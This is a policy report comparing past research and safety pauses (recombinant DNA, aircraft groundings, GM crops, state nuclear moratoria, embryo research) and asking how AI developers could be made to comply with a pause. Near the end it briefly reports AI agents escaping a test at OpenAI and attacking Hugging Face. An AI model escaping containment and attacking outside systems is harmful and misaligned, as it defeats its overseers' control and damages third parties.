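Scientists who call for a pause in their own field give up some of their own work. The best-documented reason they do so is concern about the risks. Berg said in 2015 that the members of his committee privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. He was recalling events from four decades earlier, but his account fits the committee's letter, which acknowledged that the risk was only potential. Doudna was astonished at the "breakneck pace" at which others were applying CRISPR, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. Some of the scientists who wrote the mirror life warning had spent years working towards creating mirror life.

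Another possible motive is fear of stricter rules. Fredrickson's account of the lawyers at Asilomar supports this, as does the private firms' later decision to follow the NIH Guidelines while Congress considered tougher bills. But both events came after the 1974 pause had begun, so they help explain why scientists and firms accepted controls more than why Berg's committee asked colleagues to stop. The gene-therapy organisations may have a similar motive, because a scandal over edited babies could bring new restrictions on treatments for existing patients. In public, however, they have cited safety, ethics and the lack of global governance.

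Insiders may also face a collective-action problem. Berg gave up his tumour-virus experiment in 1971, then learned that other researchers were requesting plasmids to do much the same thing, so stopping alone had not removed the danger. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale and a co-author of the mirror life report, told AAI (2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", because an escape from a single laboratory could devastate the whole world. Herzog and Parson describe a different version of the problem, in which a laboratory that pauses falls behind its rivals. That version fits mirror life poorly because there is so little to gain from winning.

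### The calls that people forget

Scientists warned about mirror life in *Science* in 1992, long before the more effective warning of 2024. They wrote that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and urged researchers to think carefully before starting. Funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported work toward creating such organisms anyway. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them.

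Studies of past moratoria have a selection problem because historians write about the pauses that took effect, while a rejected call for one may leave only a letter in an old journal. If a study covers only five successful calls, the success rate can't be calculated from it. The rate would be one in two if another five calls failed, but one in twenty if another 95 did.

AI Impacts made a small attempt to include failed proposals by looking for cases in which scientists considered whether their own research might end the world. It found five, including three in which the size of the risk was unclear. In all three, some people asked for a moratorium. The biologists of 1974 got one, but critics of sending messages to possible extraterrestrials did not, and neither had the signatories of a 2023 open letter on frontier AI when AI Impacts was writing. Three cases are too few to give a success rate,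 and they are only the ones a single author could find. Herzog and Parson counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering alone, more than all the adopted pauses in their study.

The problem affects incident-triggered pauses too, since a history of groundings leaves out accidents that grounded nothing. But investigators usually record an accident whether or not a pause follows, so a researcher could list every crash of a new airliner and count how many led to a grounding. Nobody keeps a similar register of warnings. To estimate how often warnings lead to a pause, someone would have to collect all the calls for one made in a field over a given period before checking their outcomes.

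The researcher would also have to decide what counts as success. The genome-editing calls of 2015 and 2019 failed to bring about an international moratorium, but their request that scientists not create edited children was much more successful, with He Jiankui as the known exception.

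## Did the pauses end because new evidence showed safety?

New evidence of safety was usually not why the pauses ended. Of twelve pauses that ended between 1954 and 2026, only four, all aircraft groundings, ended because investigators had found the cause of the danger and engineers or mechanics could remove it.

A pause ends because of evidence if new findings show that the hazard is small, or if someone finds the hazard's cause and removes it. It ends by procedural settlement if people agree on rules, reviews or controls while the size of the hazard is still uncertain.

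### How to tell the two endings apart

Officials who lift a pause can often point to a thick scientific report, which makes a procedural settlement look like an ending on evidence. Four questions help to separate them:

1. What did the people who started the pause require before it could end?
2. What did anyone learn about the hazard while it lasted?
3. What reasons did people give for lifting it?
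4. Would they have lifted it anyway, without the new finding?

Nobody can rerun history to answer the last question, but there are sometimes clues. In 1999, EU officials predicted that approvals of GM crops would resume once new rules were in place, long before they could know what scientists would find in the meantime. The FAA cleared the Boeing 787 without learning why its batteries had failed, so it does not always need to know the cause.

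| Pause | Required for ending | Learned during the pause | Basis for ending it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or a way to stop the molecules spreading | Very little about the hazards, but scientists had a plan for safer hosts | Containment matched to the estimated risk | Procedural: there was no safety finding to wait for |
| Influenza research, 2012–13 | Time to explain the work and review policies | No completed risk assessment | Guidelines in some countries | Procedural: researchers did not wait for the assessment |
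| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A new federal policy | A long assessment of risks and benefits | Completed deliberations and a review framework | Procedural: officials needed a policy, whatever the assessment found |
| Reactor licensing, 1979–80 | Criteria for improved safety | How the accident happened and which warnings people had missed | A list of requirements for new licences | Mixed: the findings shaped the list, but nobody measured the remaining risk |
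| GM crops, 1998–2004 | New rules for five countries, evidence of no harm for seven | EU scientific committees judged many products safe | New regulations, though the EU never admitted to a pause | Procedural: the safety findings did not break the deadlock |
| Comet, January–March 1954 | Changes to cover every suspected cause | Nothing certain about the cause | Dozens of modifications | Procedural: engineers were guessing |
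| Comet, April 1954–1958 | A new certificate | Metal fatigue had split the cabin | A redesigned fuselage | Evidence: the tests showed what to redesign |
| DC-10, 1979 | A remedy that satisfied the FAA | A maintenance method had cracked engine mounts | Inspections and a ban on the method | Evidence: the remedy followed from the finding |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | A remedy that satisfied the FAA | How to contain a battery failure, but not what had started it | A new battery design in a steel box | Mixed: the evidence was about the remedy, not the cause |
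| 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Approved changes and pilot training | False sensor data had triggered MCAS | New software, tested in flight, and training | Evidence: engineers knew the cause and changed the design to remove it |
| Boeing 737-9, January 2024 | An approved inspection | Bolts were loose or missing | A check of every aircraft | Evidence: mechanics could see whether an aircraft had the fault |
| MD-11, 2025–26 | An approved inspection and repair | A broken bearing had overloaded the parts holding the engine | New bearings, replaced on a schedule | Mixed: engineers understood the failure, but the schedule depends on calculation |

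The US suspension of gain-of-function funding that began in 2025 has no verdict because it had not ended by late November 2026.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The 737 MAX could count as mixed, since regulators who had seen the same crash data imposed different conditions. But they disagreed mainly about extra precautions, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning, not about what caused the crashes. The verdict on the funding pause would change if the assessment had persuaded officials who would otherwise have kept the pause, but NIH gave no estimate of the risk in its notice lifting it.

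Reassuring evidence does not always end a pause either. Governments kept blocking GM crops that the EU's scientists had cleared. Herzog and Parson describe a similar case. In the 1980s, governments agreed to suspend the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea. An expert panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, but its reports also included general statements about the importance of protecting the sea, so both sides could quote them. In 1993, governments turned the moratorium into a ban.

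### Why evidence is hard to get during a pause

A pause may stop the only activity that could produce the evidence needed to end it. The biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whose recollection of Asilomar opens Fredrickson's account of the meeting, asked how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting and "without taking a minimum of risk".

In 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards of the same types of molecule that it asked scientists not to make. The two requests were compatible in principle, because a few researchers could have made the molecules in a very secure laboratory while everyone else waited. But this would have taken much longer to organise than the seven-month pause allowed, and the polyoma results did not appear until 1979.

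The biologists who had stopped work also lacked the expertise to collect much of the evidence. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. The pause did not by itself prompt others to begin experiments.

Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* recounts that opponents went to court in May 1977 to block the NIH polyoma experiments, which were designed to measure the risks of recombinant DNA research. The court refused to block them in March 1978, after concluding that NIH had properly considered the consequences of recombinant DNA experiments. The opponents had some reason to object, since the researchers had to create bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA to find out whether such bacteria were harmful. But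 blocking the experiments would have prevented one of the best tests of whether the opponents' fears were justified.

Researchers have found several ways round the problem. One is a contained experiment, such as the polyoma study, in which they make a small amount of the suspect material behind physical barriers, often in a weakened host. This can answer a narrow question well, but the result may not apply to a stronger host, and people who distrust the barriers will also distrust the experiment.

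The Sequoyah reactor's low-power tests used the actual plant and crew while limiting the harm an accident could do. They could show whether water kept circulating without pumps, but could not reveal faults that appear only at full power.

A test flight can reproduce the real conditions more fully, and since it carries no passengers, a crash would normally kill far fewer people.

Desk studies avoid the physical risk. Physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider could use the long record of cosmic-ray collisions, but people assessing gain-of-function research had no comparable record of altered influenza viruses escaping and spreading among humans. They could describe how an outbreak might unfold, but their estimates depended on assumptions about the virus and how often laboratories make mistakes.

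Small-scale testing is a good way to learn when a failure would also stay small. The damage from a test flight crash doesn't spread, but a virus that escapes from a small experiment could cause a pandemic because it replicates. For that kind of hazard, researchers need strong containment before they can safely collect the evidence.

The scope of a pause also affects how much people can learn. While the NRC held up new reactors, about 70 others were running, and their operators reported equipment failures. American farmers kept growing GM crops while the EU approved none. Recombinant DNA researchers could continue experiments that the Berg letter did not cover, but these revealed little about the deferred ones. A narrow pause therefore helps people learn only if the permitted work is relevant to the hazard.

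### What is a pause worth?

To see when it makes sense to wait for evidence, suppose an activity would bring 50 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of carrying a hidden hazard that would do 1,000 units of harm. Pausing to investigate subtracts 20 units. Abandoning the activity is worth 0, so any choice with a negative value is worse.

Going ahead without investigating brings the benefit of 50 but an average loss of 100, so it is worth −50.

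Now suppose researchers use the pause to run a test that catches 80% of hazards and never raises a false alarm. Three things can happen:

- There is no hazard (90%). The activity goes ahead and brings 50, which adds 0.9 × 50 = 45 to the average.
- There is a hazard and the test catches it (8%). The activity stops, which adds 0.
- There is a hazard and the test misses it (2%). The activity goes ahead, bringing 50 but costing 1,000, which adds 0.02 × (−950) = −19.

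The total is 26, or 6 after subtracting the loss caused by the pause. If the test catches only 60% of hazards, it misses a hazard in 4% of all cases instead of 2%, and the pause is worth −13.

People could also skip the test and spend 10 on controls. If the controls cut the loss from 1,000 to 100, the average loss falls to 10. If they only halve it, the average loss is still 50.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
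|---|---|---|
| Go ahead blind | 50 − (0.1 × 1,000) | −50 |
| Pause for a test that catches 80% | 45 − 19 − 20 | 6 |
| Pause for a test that catches 60% | 45 − 38 − 20 | −13 |
| Go ahead with controls that cut the loss tenfold | 50 − 10 − (0.1 × 100) | 30 |
| Go ahead with controls that halve the loss | 50 − 10 − (0.1 × 500) | −10 |

With these numbers, a pause is better than giving up only if the test catches at least about 74% of hazards. If nobody learns anything during the pause, it lowers the payoff by 20 and leads back to the original choice.

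Going ahead under the strong controls is worth 30, which is better than pausing for even a test that catches every hazard (45 − 20 = 25). If people needed the pause to develop the controls, the 30 would fall by 20 to 10, which is still slightly better than the 6 from the 80% test. This resembles 1974–75, when biologists stopped for seven months and came back with a containment plan.

The 10% chance of a hazard is the least realistic part of the example, because in a real dispute nobody knows that chance. Going ahead is worthwhile if the chance is below 5% when going ahead blind, below 8% with the weak controls, and below 40% with the strong controls. With the strong controls, people can therefore be very unsure about the hazard and still make a sensible decision.

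Larger hazards need better controls. At a 10% chance of loss, for the activity to break even, controls must cut a loss of 1,000 by a factor of at least 2.5 and a loss of 10,000 by a factor of at least 25.

### When can controls replace an answer?

The main argument for a procedural settlement is that people can agree on precautions without agreeing about the danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe a 1975 example in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Participants disagreed about how to assess and handle the risks, but almost all accepted that every experiment needed adequate containment.

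In the example, one scientist might put the chance of a hazard at 6% and another at 30%. Both should refuse to go ahead blind, and both should accept the strong controls. They would still disagree about the weak controls, because the first scientist would expect a small gain and the second a large loss.

Going ahead with the strong controls is worth 30 only if they work. If they are useless, going ahead is worth 50 − 10 − 100 = −60. Going ahead is therefore better than giving up only if people are more than two-thirds sure that the controls work. A procedural settlement still needs evidence, but the evidence can be about the controls, which are often much easier to test than the hazard.

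The recombinant DNA settlement passes this test fairly well. Berg and his co-organisers expected weakened hosts to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", far more than the tenfold cut in the example. This was only a forecast, but researchers were supposed to test the hosts before relying on them. The organisers also wanted protection to be strictest at the start, and thought it especially important to learn whether the molecules could infect animals or plants before anyone used the method on a large scale.

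The 787's grounding also ended because of new evidence of safety, since engineers could test the battery's steel box by making a battery overheat inside it. The Comet returned to service in March 1954 without such evidence, because nobody had tested its modifications against the real danger.

The reactor settlement is an intermediate case because the NRC could check whether a plant had met its requirements but could not measure how much those requirements reduced the chance of another accident.

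The gain-of-function settlement of 2017 is harder to defend. Its main control was a review of each risky proposal, and nobody could say whether the reviewers' decisions would cut the expected loss tenfold, by half or not at all. A safety cabinet can be tested before it holds a dangerous virus, but a review panel's judgement is much harder to test, because disasters are rare and the panel would never learn what would have happened in the experiments it rejected. The review may well have been worth having, but it left the question of risk unresolved.

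A settlement can also fail to persuade people outside the field. Herzog and Parson argue that the influenza researchers' return to work in 2013 increased public concern, because people saw the risk assessment and the controls as too permissive. By contrast, they describe the early recombinant DNA rules as conservative, so officials could relax them later without mishap. Strict initial rules slow research, but relaxing them is usually easier than regaining trust after rules have been too lax.

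The European settlement on GM crops was unusual because it relied on labelling and traceability, which do not make a crop safer to eat or grow. They let shoppers avoid GM food and would help officials withdraw a product that turned out to be harmful. A label would not have prevented a dangerous crop from causing harm, and little further control was needed if the crops were as safe as the scientific reviews had found. The rules legitimately served consumer choice and trust more than safety, but they were a poor substitute for a safety finding.

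Researchers kept studying the risks after Asilomar allowed work to resume, although critics of procedural settlements also worry that such study will stop at that point. The rules burdened researchers, so they had a strong reason to find out whether the rules were necessary, and NIH paid for some of the studies. But officials were slow to act on the results. NIH's advisory committee began rewriting the guidelines in January 1977, but according to Fredrickson the new version took effect only two years later, after several hearings and 170 letters.

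The new version of the NIH rules exempted many experiments that experts now judged harmless. It also included a procedure for continually changing the rules and for abolishing them if they were no longer needed. NIH then revised them about every three months. The pause itself had ended with an agreement on procedures, but NIH eventually removed most of the controls that replaced it because of evidence.

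Waiting for the evidence before issuing any rules might have left laboratories with no common rules in the meantime. Federal law required NIH to publish a study of the environmental effects of any action likely to have significant ones. According to Fredrickson, NIH issued the guidelines first, because support for the voluntary Asilomar rules was already weakening, and finished the study sixteen months later.

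Even controls that work well may cover only part of a hazard. Herzog and Parson point out that the safety rules developed during the recombinant DNA and influenza pauses did not address the deliberate creation of dangerous organisms. Suppose that half of the average loss of 100 in the example comes from accidents and half from misuse. Controls that work as promised and cut accident losses tenfold reduce the total to 55, not 10, because the 50 from misuse remains. Going ahead is then worth 50 − 10 − 55 = −15.

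## Why do some temporary pauses last for decades?

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The pause was still in force fifty years later because the state had no control over whether that condition was met. In 1975 federal officials required an ethics board to review research on embryos. The resulting pause in research lasted because the board that could have approved the work ceased to exist in 1980.

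### A condition outside California's control

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Utilities stored it in pools of water beside their reactors. They had built the pools for short-term storage because they expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing. Reprocessing did not develop as they had hoped, and the pools began to fill. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, put the national stock of spent fuel at about 8,000 metric tons and cited a forecast of 72,000 by 2000. A reactor with a full pool might have to shut down because its operators would have nowhere to put the fuel they removed.

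California's 1976 law barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it found that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of nuclear waste existed and that the federal government had approved it. The commission could do nothing to bring about either condition. Once it found that both had been met, it had to report the finding to the legislature, and either house could reject it within 100 legislative days.

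Two utilities sued in 1978, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power in this way. A district court agreed, and found that the law had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". But an appeals court upheld the disposal condition, and so did the Supreme Court in April 1983. The federal government controls nuclear safety, while states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense. The Court accepted California's explanation that its concern was economic, because without a disposal site nobody could predict what a plant would cost or whether a full waste storage pool would force it to close. Officially, the missing evidence was about cost, although people also worried that the waste might leak.

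At the time, the condition looked achievable. Congress had passed a law on waste disposal in 1982, and the federal government was due to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the repository, but President Barack Obama withdrew support for the project. Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* reports that congressional auditors later concluded the reasons were political, not technical. The law still makes Yucca Mountain the first destination for the waste, so the government cannot simply choose another site. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) also lists technical and legal challenges, poor management and rising costs as obstacles.

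According to *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle* (Owens, 2026), engineers have solved most of the technical problems of nuclear waste disposal, but governments struggle to find politically acceptable sites. In tests at a Canadian warehouse, for example, remote-controlled machines stack 8,000-kilogram clay blocks, each built around a container for spent fuel, in a life-sized copy of a tunnel. Such research cannot end California's pause unless the federal government also approves a disposal method. The Energy Commission has never made the required finding.

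### Eleven states and no repository

By 2006, eleven states required a finding about waste disposal before anyone could build a reactor, according to *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell 2006), a memorandum for Wisconsin legislators. The table combines that survey with the outcomes listed in *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

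| State | What had to exist first | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | A demonstrated, federally approved means of disposal | In force |
| Connecticut | A demonstrated, federally approved means of disposal | Partly lifted in 2022 |
| Illinois | The same, or the legislature's approval of a particular plant | Repealed in 2026 |
| Kentucky | A demonstrated, federally approved means of disposal | Repealed in 2017 |
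| Maine | A working disposal facility | In force |
| Massachusetts | A working disposal facility | In force |
| Oregon | A licensed repository | In force |
| West Virginia | A facility that had operated for 24 months | Repealed in 2022 |
| Wisconsin | A facility, in the US or abroad, with room for all the state's waste | Repealed in 2016 |
| Montana | Containment with "no reasonable chance" of escape | Repealed in 2021 |
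| New Jersey | A safe disposal method that met federal standards | Repealed in 2026 |

The conditions varied widely, but no state that lifted its restriction did so because a regulator found the condition had been met. Montana's condition was probably impossible to meet, since it covered escapes from any cause, including acts of God.

Before a new nuclear plant can be built in Massachusetts, the legislature must find that there is a disposal facility, adequate emergency plans, emissions standards and a way to dismantle old plants, and that the new plant is the best way to meet energy needs. Voters must also approve the plant in a statewide ballot. If each of these six requirements independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be about 26%.

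The Nuclear Energy Institute counts eight states with moratoria, four of which are in the table. Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval for a new plant, which lawmakers could give at any time. The institute says that Minnesota is waiting for a disposal site, but the statute that Lovell quotes simply forbids new plants, and the U.S. Department of Energy also calls it an outright ban.

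### Why states changed their minds

The repeals followed a change in what states wanted from nuclear power. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* linked the early repeals to climate policy. By 2026 states also needed more electricity. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists rising demand from AI, manufacturing and electrification first among the reasons for reconsidering the moratoria. The institute wants more reactors built, but politicians who supported repeal gave similar reasons.

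New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed that state's repeal on 8 April 2026, after a campaign in which electricity prices had been a major issue. Sherrill said the old law required a method of waste disposal that "quite literally, does not exist". According to the State of New Jersey, the new law lets the state approve a plant if its waste storage complies with federal rules. Sherrill pointed out that plants had used such storage for 40 years with a perfect safety record. That record is good evidence about storage over the next few decades, but not over the thousands of years that the waste remains dangerous. New Jersey's lawmakers had decided that the state could approve new reactors before the longer-term question was answered.

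For much of their history, state moratoria on new nuclear reactors may have stopped few projects. Utilities were not starting new reactors in other states either, so they had little reason to spend money fighting for repeal. The moratoria mattered more once states wanted new plants again.

California has moved more slowly. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have let the state approve certain federally licensed reactors, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). Its sponsor, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, had to settle for a study of whether new plants could help the state reach its clean-energy goals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on 30 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). Calderon said state agencies left nuclear power out of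 their 2021 models of a clean electricity system because of the moratorium. If so, the moratorium also discouraged officials from studying what the state lost by keeping it.

Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, found that the state's lawmakers now worried much less about spent fuel than about their clean-energy goals. A disposal site may still be established. Camacho and Northey (2026), in *Nuclear waste delivers a political haymaker*, reported that five other states were competing in August to host federally backed nuclear campuses that might take spent fuel. But all six repeals came before that competition had produced a site.

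### The ethics board that lapsed

After the US Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, many people feared that scientists would do more research on aborted fetuses. The federal health department suspended funding for research on living embryos and fetuses, and in 1974 Congress turned the suspension into a four-month moratorium while a national commission prepared advice. The department issued rules in 1975 and lifted the moratorium.

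Those rules required review by the Ethics Advisory Board, whose charter and funding expired in 1980. The requirement stayed in force with no board to carry out the reviews, which created what Herzog and Parson call a de facto moratorium. Congress had not voted for this second moratorium, and no official had to defend it. To end it, however, someone would have had to re-establish the board and take responsibility for research that many voters considered immoral.

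In 1985 Congress replaced the de facto moratorium with an explicit prohibition, which lasted until 1993. Together they blocked federal funding for about thirteen years, the first five without a vote. Congress restricted funding again in the mid-1990s through the budget clause it still renews every year. Herzog and Parson found no attempt to justify the de facto moratorium by citing uncertain risks, so better safety evidence would probably not have ended it.

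The research remained controversial for reasons beyond the board's disappearance, and a working board might have rejected many proposals. But researchers would at least have received decisions they could challenge or use to improve their next application.

### The same waste problem, settled in two years

The lack of a repository also stopped federal reactor licensing in 2012, but only for two years. The NRC had long maintained that it could safely license reactors while the country looked for a way to dispose of their waste. New York, New Jersey and others challenged this position, known as the Waste Confidence Decision, and a federal appeals court ruled against the NRC. The NRC then stopped making final licensing decisions, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In 2014 it adopted a new rule on storing spent fuel and resumed licensing, although the country still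 had no repository.

The NRC's pause was much easier to end than California's because the NRC could write the rule it needed, while California's Energy Commission had to wait for the federal government. The NRC also had applicants waiting for licences and a court ruling that identified what it had to correct. The quick ending did not mean that permanent disposal had become any easier. New York and New Jersey, which had brought the court case, were both promoting new reactors by 2026.

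### What keeps a pause short

A pause is more likely to be short if the people waiting for it to end can help meet its condition. An airline can replace a suspect part on a grounded aircraft, but a California utility has to wait for the federal government to open a nuclear waste repository. When the chance of meeting a condition is low each year, a pause can last for decades. A condition with a 50% chance of being met each year has about a 97% chance of being met within five years. If the annual chance is 2%, the condition has a 36% chance of remaining unmet after fifty years.

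A pause is also more likely to end if a particular body has to decide by a set date. The 1974 moratorium on fetal research had a time limit and a commission preparing advice, and it ended the following year. Deadlines do not always work. The federal government missed its 1998 deadline for accepting spent nuclear fuel, and the gain-of-function review took more than three years instead of one. An expiry date still forces supporters of a pause to act if they want to keep it. Congress, for example, renews its clause on embryo research every year.

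Someone who wants a decision must also be able to force one. The utilities sued to force one in California but lost. Embryo researchers depended on government funding and could not make the government appoint a board. Money alone may not be enough either, since the countries that exported GM crops won their case against the European Union but the ruling had little immediate effect.

These factors can shorten a pause, but they don't ensure that ending it is wise. Companies that lose money each day may press a regulator to accept weak evidence, and a body that sets its own condition for ending a pause can relax it. A legislature could guard against both by requiring an independent body to report on a fixed date and then voting on whether to continue the pause. The report would not settle how serious the risk is, but lawmakers would have to say whether they still considered the condition necessary.

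### The case for a long pause

The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a group that opposes new reactors in California, argues that the state should keep its moratorium because the waste problem is still unsolved. In Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, the group's director, Haakon Williams, says that the country is no closer to a responsible solution than it was fifty years ago. On this view, a greater need for electricity does not make the waste any less dangerous. The moratorium is working as intended, and the federal government is to blame for how long it has lasted.

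Opponents of new reactors also repeat the economic argument that the Supreme Court accepted in 1983, that nobody can calculate the full cost of a reactor without knowing what will happen to its fuel. They would rather invest in renewable energy, geothermal plants and batteries, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). There is some evidence that this can work in California, where solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal plants produced 70% of the electricity generated in the state in 2025, up from about 49% in 2020. But California imports about a quarter of its electricity, some of it from gas, coal and nuclear plants.

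This is a good argument against dropping a condition just because it has become inconvenient. It is a weaker defence of the moratorium's effect on waste, because the 1976 law exempted some plants, including Diablo Canyon, which has added to California's spent fuel since it started running in the mid-1980s. The moratorium prevented waste from new plants, but it gave the federal government little reason to deal with the waste already there.

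Delay can also make a dispute easier to resolve. Herzog and Parson note that scientists eventually found ways to obtain stem cells without embryos, which eased part of the moral conflict over embryo research. They also say the setbacks to embryonic stem cell research were substantial, especially for early work too far from a marketable treatment to attract private money.

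## What made people comply, and what could make AI developers comply?

People complied with past pauses mostly because they needed a licence, a certificate, a grant or colleagues' respect from whoever imposed the pause. AI developers need much less from governments. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get approval before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it.

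### Peers and research money

The Berg letter of 1974 had no legal force, but its signatories were among the most respected biologists in their field. Anyone who ignored them would eventually have had to publish the results to colleagues who had paused their own work. The pause was also narrow and short, deferring two types of experiment for seven months. Peer pressure was weaker when the rewards were greater. At UCSF, researchers racing to clone the insulin gene continued for weeks after learning they were breaking the NIH rules. He Jiankui edited embryos to start pregnancies although scientific bodies had urged against it.

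NIH made its rules a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that broke them risked its funding as well as its reputation. NIH couldn't impose the rules on private companies, but most adopted them because Congress was considering stricter laws. Walters estimates that the pause and the early rules together delayed the field by two or three years at most.

The 2014 funding pause was easy to enforce because the government only had to withhold money. The burden fell on a small group of researchers, some of whom could not tell whether their work would continue. The government could not enforce the pause on privately funded laboratories or those in other countries. The US policy of July 2026 reaches some private work by putting an institution's other federal funding at risk. A university that receives $100 million a year in federal life-science funding could lose up to $500 million over a single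 violation. The policy gives the government no such leverage over a company that takes no federal money.

### Licences, certificates and votes

The NRC enforced its 1979 pause by issuing no reactor licences. It did not have to catch violators, because a reactor takes years to build and no utility could have run one secretly. The industry estimated that each delayed reactor cost consumers $2 million a week in interest. The pause did not cover the 70 reactors that already had licences, and the NRC has no authority over reactors abroad.

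Airlines also have little chance of secretly flying a grounded aircraft. Grounding its 28 MD-11s cost FedEx about $175 million, or roughly $6 million each. The FAA's orders bind American operators, and foreign regulators usually follow them, but in 1979 European regulators let DC-10s fly again before the FAA did.

Five European Union governments could keep GM crops off the market because together they could block a majority in the Council, and the Commission chose not to act without one. Farmers elsewhere went on planting the crops. US industry groups estimated that the block cost American exporters about $300 million a year. The five governments paid little themselves, so they had no financial reason to stop blocking approvals. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, gave up their own experiments, which may be one reason their pause was short.

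### Permission to continue or an order to stop

Some activities may continue only with an authority's permission, while others may continue until an authority orders them to stop. If officials do nothing because they are slow, divided or unsure, a company must stop under the first rule but can carry on under the second.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could hold back new reactors simply by not licensing them. To stop similar reactors that were already operating, it would have had to order them to shut down, and it left most of them running.

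The default also affects how much evidence a regulator sees, because an applicant for a licence has a reason to run tests and share the results. A regulator who wants to issue an order usually has to justify it, often with information that only the company has. Aviation lies between the two. An airliner in service may fly until the FAA grounds it, but the FAA certified the design, knows who operates it and receives reports of faults. Even so, the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash.

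The effect of a staff shortage depends on whether AI models need approval before they are sold. Suppose companies finish 40 models a year and the regulator has the staff to examine ten. If each model needs approval, the other 30 have to wait, including safe ones. If models can be sold until the regulator orders them off the market, those 30 go on sale unexamined, including any dangerous ones.

A rule can look like a licensing requirement and still let developers release models by default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit how strong the requirement was.

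### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power to halt the use of a model. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement for general-purpose models began on time.

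*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office can use in turn. First, it can demand documents. Second, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Finally, the Commission can demand changes. It can ask a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*).

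Although the article uses the word "request", a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, or about 55 days of EU sales for a company that earns a fifth of its revenue there. A company that expected a longer withdrawal might find it cheaper to pay the fine once and carry on, unless it feared further penalties or the loss of customers.

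A company can also avoid an order by settling with the Commission. If it offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

The power to withdraw a model applies only to models on the market, so it does not cover one that a company is still training or using only internally. The Commission might be able to demand safer testing to reduce risk, but Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. This gap matters because the most serious known loss of control in 2026 involved experimental models. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

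The Commission has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a spokesman, asked about the OpenAI incidents, said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

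### American laws and export controls

American states have mostly required companies to disclose what they are doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. The laws aimed to make developers publish their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. California's law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets officials halt a training run, internal use or a release. Both can still support other ways of securing compliance, because agencies need to know about an incident before they can respond to it.

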